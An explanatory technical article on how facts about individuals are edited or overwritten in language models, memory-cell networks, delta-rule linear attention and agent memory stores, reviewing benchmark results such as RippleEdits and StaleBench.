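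Scores also depend on the scoring rule. AlphaEdit's score rises from 31 to 73 per cent if a fact counts as kept whenever the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the edit's new one. Many earlier papers used this easier measure.

### One name, one key

Because of causal masking, the vector at "Alice" is the same whether the rest of the question is about her father or her mother. Edits to both facts therefore use the same key, but a matrix can map a key to only one value. If the target values are $v_1^*$ for the father and $v_2^*$ for the mother, weighted equally, the best compromise is their average, which may represent neither fact properly.

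When Dong and colleagues used MEMIT to write in both a new fact and its consequences, the success rate for the original edit fell from 99.8 to 90 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 99 to 87 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They attribute the drop to making several edits to the same subject. A version of MEMIT designed to handle such edits raised the rates to 98 and 97 per cent.

In this respect, the edited layer works somewhat like an individual slot, with one entry per name used for several attributes. But the editing method determines which layer and key are used, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally stores its record of Alice there.

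### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME's designers looked for the layers where a fact seemed to originate and edited there. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Peter Hase and others, which found that a fact's location is a poor guide to where editing works best. An edit elsewhere could still change the model's answer, just as a new address pinned to the cover of an address book changes what readers find, wherever the original entry is.

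Cao and colleagues studied what changes inside GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B after a successful edit. They split each answer's log probability into contributions from different parts of the network. Attention in the middle and late layers did most to raise the new answer's probability, while attention and MLPs together lowered the old answer's. The old fact may therefore still be in the weights but be outweighed by the new one, though this analysis can't establish that because it only measures contributions.

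### Six tests of one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit requires its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, also tests whether other facts stay the same. They illustrate its six tests with an invented fact, that the musician Prince has a brother called Nicholas Carminowe:

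| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas |
| Compositionality I | Include Nicholas's profession among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Name Nicholas as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name |
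| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Still give the same answer about Prince's mother |

Even here, the right result is hard to define. Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother is, but they also describe a rule that gives a person the same mother as a new sibling. Either result could be right, depending on how the two became siblings.

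They counted only edits that had worked, and only tests that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even with these allowances, three methods applied to GPT-2 XL passed only 14 to 39 per cent of the tests of logical generalization, both kinds of compositionality and relation specificity. The pass rate on alias tests was at least 87 per cent in every setting. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models generally do worse on questions that require more steps.

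In a sample of ROME's failures on Llama 7B, the model gave the old answer in about a fifth of cases. In the rest, the edit had disturbed the related fact without correctly updating it, and the model gave a different wrong answer or avoided answering, for instance by calling the answer "unknown".

Dong and colleagues point out that some failures may be due to the benchmark. For example, a test may teach a model which university someone graduated from, then require it to infer the university's city. If the model has the wrong city stored for that university, it can reason correctly and still fail. They therefore wrote versions of the tests that use the model's own stored facts or supply the missing fact in the question.

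### Changes that should happen and changes that shouldn't

A method might pass more tests simply by changing more of what the model knows. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J. For each edit, they assembled one set of related facts that should change and another that should stay the same. On average, the methods made 62.5 per cent of the required changes but also disturbed 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

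AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect other knowledge, disturbed 71 per cent of the other facts. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures, making 68 per cent of the required changes and disturbing 54 per cent of the other facts. Disturbance was more common when the keys of the protected facts lay close together or close to the key of the edit, much like the overlap between Alice and Dan. This is a correlation, since Huang and colleagues didn't vary the overlap themselves.

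Huang and colleagues chose protected facts close to the edit, which could include other facts about the same person, so the 65 per cent disturbance rate doesn't apply to everything a model knows. The 62.5 per cent also isn't comparable with scores on the original RippleEdits tests, because they built their own sets of facts. When they checked the sets for 200 RippleEdits edits, 92.5 per cent had no errors or conflicts in the facts they inspected, so mistakes in the sets are unlikely to explain most of the disturbance.

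### Aliases work better than descriptions

The largest gap on RippleEdits is between questions that use another name for the subject and questions that reach the subject through a description. Park and colleagues report both for 100 edits about popular subjects, each tested separately. AlphaEdit passed every alias test and none of the description tests (Compositionality II). Cao and colleagues provide a partial check with 120 edits, of which 73 had description tests. The table gives the percentage passed:

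| Source | Method and model | Aliases | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 100 | 0 |
| Park and colleagues | SUIT | 100 | 0 |
| Park and colleagues | MEMIT | 13 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | ROME, GPT2-XL | 53 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | ROME, Llama 2 7B | 73 | 4 |
| Cao and colleagues | MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 79 | 3 |

Park and colleagues report only proportions, not the number of tests. In the full benchmark, edits about popular subjects have 3.9 description tests each on average, so 100 edits might supply about 390 tests, or far fewer after filtering. If a method fails all of $n$ independent tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its true success rate is roughly $3/n$, which is under 1 per cent for 390 tests but 10 per cent for 30. Tests of the same edit aren't fully independent, so a measured success rate of zero is even less certain than these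 bounds suggest.

The perfect alias score doesn't hold in every study either. Huang and colleagues measured about 62 per cent on aliases for AlphaEdit after hundreds of sequential edits. Cohen and colleagues found description scores of 14 to 39 per cent in GPT-2 XL, well above zero. They had excluded questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit, which may explain part of the difference. A model that couldn't identify the founder of Paisley Park Records before the edit will fail the description test even if the edit works.

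Still, the gap between names and descriptions makes sense given how the edits work. An edit takes effect when the vector at a name produces a key like the one the editor recorded. Different forms of a name often lead to similar vectors in the early layers, which fits the finding that many of them share an entity cell. In "the founder of Paisley Park Records", no token names Prince, so the model must work out who is meant. Park and colleagues edited the fifth to ninth of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers. If the model identifies Prince only after those layers, it does so too late to trigger the edit.

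Under this explanation, an individual's names share an access point, but descriptions can bypass it. Every name and role should lead to the same record, and an edit at that point would meet this criterion only for names. Cao and colleagues' tests of two methods, SAKE and MEGA, lend it some support. Both methods change activations in later layers instead of weights, and they passed 24 to 45 per cent of the description tests. But both use a separate detector to decide whether a question concerns the edit, so the later layers may not be the reason for their success. A better test would be to make the same weight edit at different depths and compare the model's answers to questions that use descriptions.

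### Writing in the consequences

If an edit doesn't spread to related facts, engineers can edit those facts as well. *ChainEdit* does this by taking rules from a database of facts, asking the model which ones hold generally, and using them to work out what else should change. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised the score for logical generalization from 19 to 59 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also edit related facts together, while limiting changes that would affect protected facts. Their method rejects some edits as too risky. It scored 72 per cent on both logical generalization and relation specificity in Llama 3 8B, compared with 63 and 59 per cent for the best alternatives. They acknowledge that testing additional facts the method hadn't used would be a stronger check of whether edits generalize.

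These methods make a model more consistent without giving it one central record. The engineer updates several records and has to decide in advance which ones depend on the edit. That again depends on how Alice came to have a new father.

### Prompts and further training

A simpler option is to state the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this with sentences beginning "Imagine that", and the models did better than after editing with ROME. On a set of randomly chosen facts, Llama 7B averaged 83 per cent across the six tests with the prompt and 49 per cent with ROME. GPT-3, which they tested only with prompts, passed 66 to 91 per cent of the description tests, depending on the set of facts. Attention can bring in a fact from the prompt at any layer, so the model doesn't depend on a key at the person's name to use it.

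Cao and colleagues found the opposite with another prompting method. The models nearly always gave the new fact when asked directly, but the method passed none of the description tests and at most 5 per cent of the alias tests. The two groups prompted the models differently and used different rules for choosing questions, and it isn't clear which difference matters more.

Prompts also create a conflict between the text and the weights, which the model must resolve each time it answers. In a separate test by Cao and colleagues, prompting preserved only 17 per cent of unrelated facts in GPT2-XL and 34 per cent in Llama 2 7B, while ROME preserved 86 and 91 per cent. When a question cast doubt on the new fact, the models kept to it at most 6 per cent of the time. It isn't obvious that a model should always follow the prompt. Hase and colleagues note that developers want a chatbot to accept true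 corrections but resist false claims from users.

Another option is to train the model further on the new fact. Dong and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Llama 3 8B learned every new fact and passed 99 per cent of the alias tests, but only 24 per cent of the logical generalization tests. Training on the fact alone thus left much the same gap as a direct edit. Training on its consequences as well raised the logical generalization score to 66 per cent.

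Most of these tests replace a true fact with a false one, because researchers can easily check what the model knew before. People who ask for a correction want a false fact replaced with a true one. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found it harder to correct a model's mistakes than to insert falsehoods. The success rates above may therefore be too optimistic for someone who wants a model to stop getting their date of birth wrong. That correction also has ripple effects, since the model would have to change the person's age.

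## Models and memory systems with explicit slots

A transformer's weights have no designated slot for each fact that an engineer might want to edit. Designers can instead build in slots, either inside the network or in a separate program that stores records for the model to read. Overwriting a fact is then simple, as long as each new statement reaches the right slot.

### One memory cell per entity

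Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, introduced a network that reads a story one sentence at a time and stores what it has read in about 5 to 20 memory cells. Cell $j$ has a key $w_j$, which stays fixed during reading, and a content vector $h_j$, which can change. When a sentence with vector $s$ arrives, a gate $g_j$ sets how much the cell changes:

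$$g_j=\sigma(s\cdot h_j+s\cdot w_j),\qquad h_j\leftarrow\frac{h_j+g_j\tilde h_j}{\lVert h_j+g_j\tilde h_j\rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tilde h_j$ is a proposed change that the network computes from the sentence, the key and the old content. Dividing each content vector by its length keeps all of them equally long, so older information fades as the network adds more.

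Suppose a story reads, "Mary picked up the ball. Mary went to the garden." The first sentence should open the gates of two cells, because it matches the keys for Mary and the ball. The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, but the ball's cell now contains information about Mary, so the term $s\cdot h_j$ can open that cell's gate. The network can then record that the ball is in the garden.

Henaff and colleagues tested the network on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short machine-generated stories. With 10,000 training examples per task, it was the first model to keep its error rate at or below 5 per cent on every task, and its average error was 0.5 per cent. They trained it ten times on each task and kept the run that did best on validation data. With 1,000 examples per task, it failed 15 tasks, while a memory network, which stores the whole story and searches it when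 asked a question, failed 11.

They also examined the cells' contents after the network read a story, using a version whose keys were tied to particular words. The cells for people and objects contained the right locations. For example, the milk's cell was closest to "garden", where Mary had left it. The cells for rooms contained nothing useful, probably because none of the task's questions were about who was in a room. Even a network with a cell for each entity may store only the facts needed to answer its training questions.

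### Why these networks gave way to transformers

Text written by people was much harder. In *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected 488 paragraphs about processes such as photosynthesis. On questions about whether something was created, destroyed or moved, the Recurrent Entity Network was right 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for always giving the most common answer. On questions about where this happened, the network scored 8 per cent, while a new model that reread the whole paragraph at every step scored 36 per cent. The researchers suggest that the older network suited data with many examples from a few simple settings and a small vocabulary.

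The network also has to select what to store before it receives the question. In a test of filling in missing names in children's books, Henaff and colleagues report 62 per cent accuracy for their best version and up to 73 per cent for systems that could use the question while searching the story.

Training speed probably mattered as well. A recurrent network has to finish one sentence before starting the next. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that a transformer can process all positions in parallel, which makes it practical to train on very large amounts of text. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the memory cells, so they don't show that the cells were a mistake.

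### Overwriting with the delta rule

Many newer models again have a memory that changes as they read. Standard attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, while linear attention combines them in a grid of numbers $S$ whose size never changes. In the simplest version, the model adds each new value $v$ under its key $k$:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v\,k^{\top}$$

To read the memory, the model multiplies the grid by a query. This memory never removes anything, so Schlag and colleagues proposed replacing the addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting method from 1960. It first retrieves the value stored under the key, then removes that value and writes the new one:

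$$S_t=S_{t-1}\underbrace{-\,\beta\,(S_{t-1}k)\,k^{\top}}_{\text{remove}}\;\underbrace{+\,\beta\,v\,k^{\top}}_{\text{write}}$$

The model computes the strength $\beta$, between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the key has length 1 and $\beta$ is 1, then $S_tk=S_{t-1}k-S_{t-1}k+v=v$, so the key now retrieves only the new value.

Suppose Ann's key is (1, 0), Bob's is (0, 1), Leeds is (3, 1) and York is (1, 2). Both people live in Leeds, and then Ann moves to York. The grid before the move, after an additive update and after a delta update is

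$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After the additive update, Ann's key retrieves (4, 3), the sum of the Leeds and York vectors, whereas after the delta update it retrieves only York. Bob's key retrieves Leeds in both cases. If $\beta$ were 0.5, Ann's key would retrieve (2, 1.5) after the delta update, halfway between the two cities' vectors.

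At full strength, the delta rule performs the same calculation as the simplest rank-one edit, but the model applies it to temporary memory while reading, without an engineer choosing the fact. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the rule writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one. If the text repeats that Ann lives in York, a delta memory doesn't change, while an additive memory stores York twice.

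*KDA+* (2026) notes that one gate controls both removing and writing in the original rule. According to *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026), a newer version, Gated DeltaNet-2, controls them separately. This could help with a sentence such as "Ann has left Leeds", which invalidates Ann's old address without giving a new one.

### When keys overlap

The delta rule has the same weakness as a rank-one edit to the weights. If Bob's key overlaps with Ann's, updating Ann's location to York also shifts Bob's value towards York. With keys of 64 numbers, at most 64 can be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap once a long text needs more than 64 keys.

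Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, try to reduce this interference. Their rule corrects only the strength of the link between one key and one value, moving it towards a target $c$:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}-\beta\,(v^{\top}S_{t-1}k-c)\,v\,k^{\top}$$

An update disturbs another pair only if both the keys and the values overlap, but this also makes it harder to replace an old value. If the vectors for Leeds and York are at right angles, writing York under Ann's key leaves Leeds there, and reading the key returns their sum. To remove Leeds, the model has to address the pair of Ann and Leeds directly, with a target of 0, or let it fade through a separate forget gate. This works better for tracking the contents of a box, which can hold several objects, than for tracking where a person lives, where a new value should replace the old one.

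### Swaps and current models

The delta rule can also perform a swap in one step if the model can use a larger $\beta$. Take the key $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, a new value of zero and a $\beta$ of 2. The update then multiplies the grid by

$$I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges Ann's column with Bob's. Because the memory changes at every token, a hundred swaps need a hundred updates but no extra layers.

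Hartl and colleagues attribute the state-tracking ability of delta-rule models to values of $\beta$ between 1 and 2, where an update can reverse part of the memory. Their own model, KronLSTM, keeps $\beta$ below 1, so its updates can't do this. They still report strong performance on recall and state-tracking benchmarks in comparisons with four other linear-attention designs. These models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, far less than a frontier model.

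Hartl and colleagues also note that frontier models with linear attention combine it with some standard attention layers. These models have a memory they can overwrite, but their standard attention layers can still attend to the old value in the text. Even a pure delta-rule model has no labelled slot for Ann. It learns its keys during training, and they have to distinguish attributes as well as people. If "Ann plays the cello" produced the same key as "Ann lives in York", the model would overwrite York with the cello.

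### Matching a new fact to an old record

An AI agent that works with someone for months usually can't fit the whole history into its prompt. Many agents therefore use a separate memory program, which stores facts as text and retrieves a few when a question arrives. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) divides memory updates into two parts. A "keyer" determines whether a new statement concerns a fact already in the store, and a "mechanism" either overwrites the old statement or marks it as invalid.

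Murshed tested these parts on 468 facts from Wikidata that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A store that kept every statement and searched by similarity returned an outdated one first for 53 per cent of the questions. The table shows how often overwriting stores returned the current value first. In the last column, every statement after the first uses a short name, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard:

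| How the store recognises the same fact | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 86% | 51% |
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97% | 17% |
| Approximate match with that list | 97% | 71% |
| Match with a list that includes the short forms | 97% | 78% |
| Experimenter supplies the correct match | 98% | 83% |
| Approximate match, also applied to the question | 99% | 83% |

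Perfect matching still scores only 83 per cent with short names because the search has to connect "Marcelo Ebrard" in the question with "Ebrard" in the store. Applying the name matcher to the question as well removes much of that difficulty. Murshed generated these short names by rule and didn't test pronouns, so ordinary conversation would probably be harder.

### An obsolete fact beside the current one

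A model can answer incorrectly even when its memory store retrieves the current fact. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same statement first for every question. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other returned them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly with the first store and 33 per cent with the second. GLM-4.6 answered 98 and 68 per cent correctly.

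These statements had no dates, so a reader couldn't tell which of two teams was current. When Murshed added the years, Qwen scored 98 per cent with both stores and GLM-4.6 scored 97 and 96 per cent, so most of the gap came from the missing dates.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, provide stronger evidence that old facts mislead models. They numbered the statements in each prompt and told the model that a higher number meant a newer fact. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model the current statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old version of the current one. Accuracy fell from 100 to 45 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 88 per cent in Qwen3-14B, and the models gave the old value in all 50 new errors.

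In another test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 per cent as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although the text always included the newest statement.

The new facts in these tests were invented, and the old ones were often true. In one prompt, a statement that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* is followed by a statement that Thomas Kyd did. The model's stored knowledge may have made it more likely to answer Beaumarchais, so Poikarayil and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to the old statement being in the prompt. They also didn't examine whether attention drift was involved.

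### Marking old values as superseded

A memory program can hide old facts that could mislead a model, rather than delete them. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, label each slot with a subject, a relation and a scope. When a person changes jobs, their system links the old employer to the new one and hides the old one from questions about the present. It can still retrieve the old employer for questions about the past. The employer's location has its own slot, so the job change doesn't affect it.

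They tested the system with GPT-5.6 Luna on 78 questions about updated knowledge and 100 that require several connected facts:

| Version | Updated knowledge | Connected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 74% |
| Old values stay visible | 60% | 51% |
| Facts don't share slots | 90% | 64% |
| Records built without seeing the question | 82% | 56% |

Accuracy fell most when the system stopped hiding old values. The slots' contribution is harder to determine, because removing them also leaves conflicting values visible, yet accuracy fell much less. Li and Li caution that each change can also affect which facts the system extracts. The full system rereads the stored history for every question and builds its slots from it as needed.

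How a program displays an old value also affects the model's accuracy. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, compared two ways of answering questions about the past. The model gave 79 correct answers out of 81 with records that mentioned the previous value in a sentence, and 72 with a graph that kept each version as a separate link. Spencer attributes the difference to the old links showing the model outdated values again.

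A program can also correctly mark a value as outdated but not use that mark when it searches. Murshed found this in Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph. Its default search returned the current value first for 35 per cent of 150 facts. When Murshed made the search put valid facts first, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

### Facts in the wrong slot

In one of Spencer's tests, a memory system stored a user's permanent allergy in a slot for their state of health. When the user later caught a cold, the system stored it in the same slot, replacing the allergy. The overwriting worked as designed, but the slot was too broad. Spencer checked 161 facts and found that the systems had put 75 per cent of them in the right category for how long that kind of fact should last.

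An update can also change facts about the wrong entity. ERASE, another method that Murshed tested, retrieves the five stored facts most similar to a new statement and prompts a language model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. When the model was Qwen2.5-14B, ERASE deleted facts about entities that the new statement didn't mention. For 13 per cent of the 150 test facts, no version of the fact remained among the results.

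GLM-4.6 made better decisions, and the current value came first for 95 per cent of the facts. With short names, that fell to 71 per cent because the old statement used the full name and often wasn't among the five the model considered.

Keeping the original statements makes such mistakes easier to correct, as with the log program. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite their notes on how to solve problems. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles without notes. After rewriting its notes ten times based on the correct solutions, it solved only 53 per cent of them. Agents that could keep the original examples did better in a related test. The notes were about methods rather than people, but a bad rewrite of a person's record would lose information in the same way.

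Narrower slots would have preserved the allergy information, but they can leave outdated facts in place. If "lives in" and "has a home in" were separate slots, Ann's move to York could update one and leave Leeds in the other. Some attributes also need room for several values, since a person can have two allergies or hold two posts at once.

A slot makes it easy to replace a value, but the system must still identify which individual and which attribute a new statement concerns. "Ann is staying in Bath" might be about Ann the baker or Ann the nurse, and it might mean that she has moved there or is on holiday for a week.
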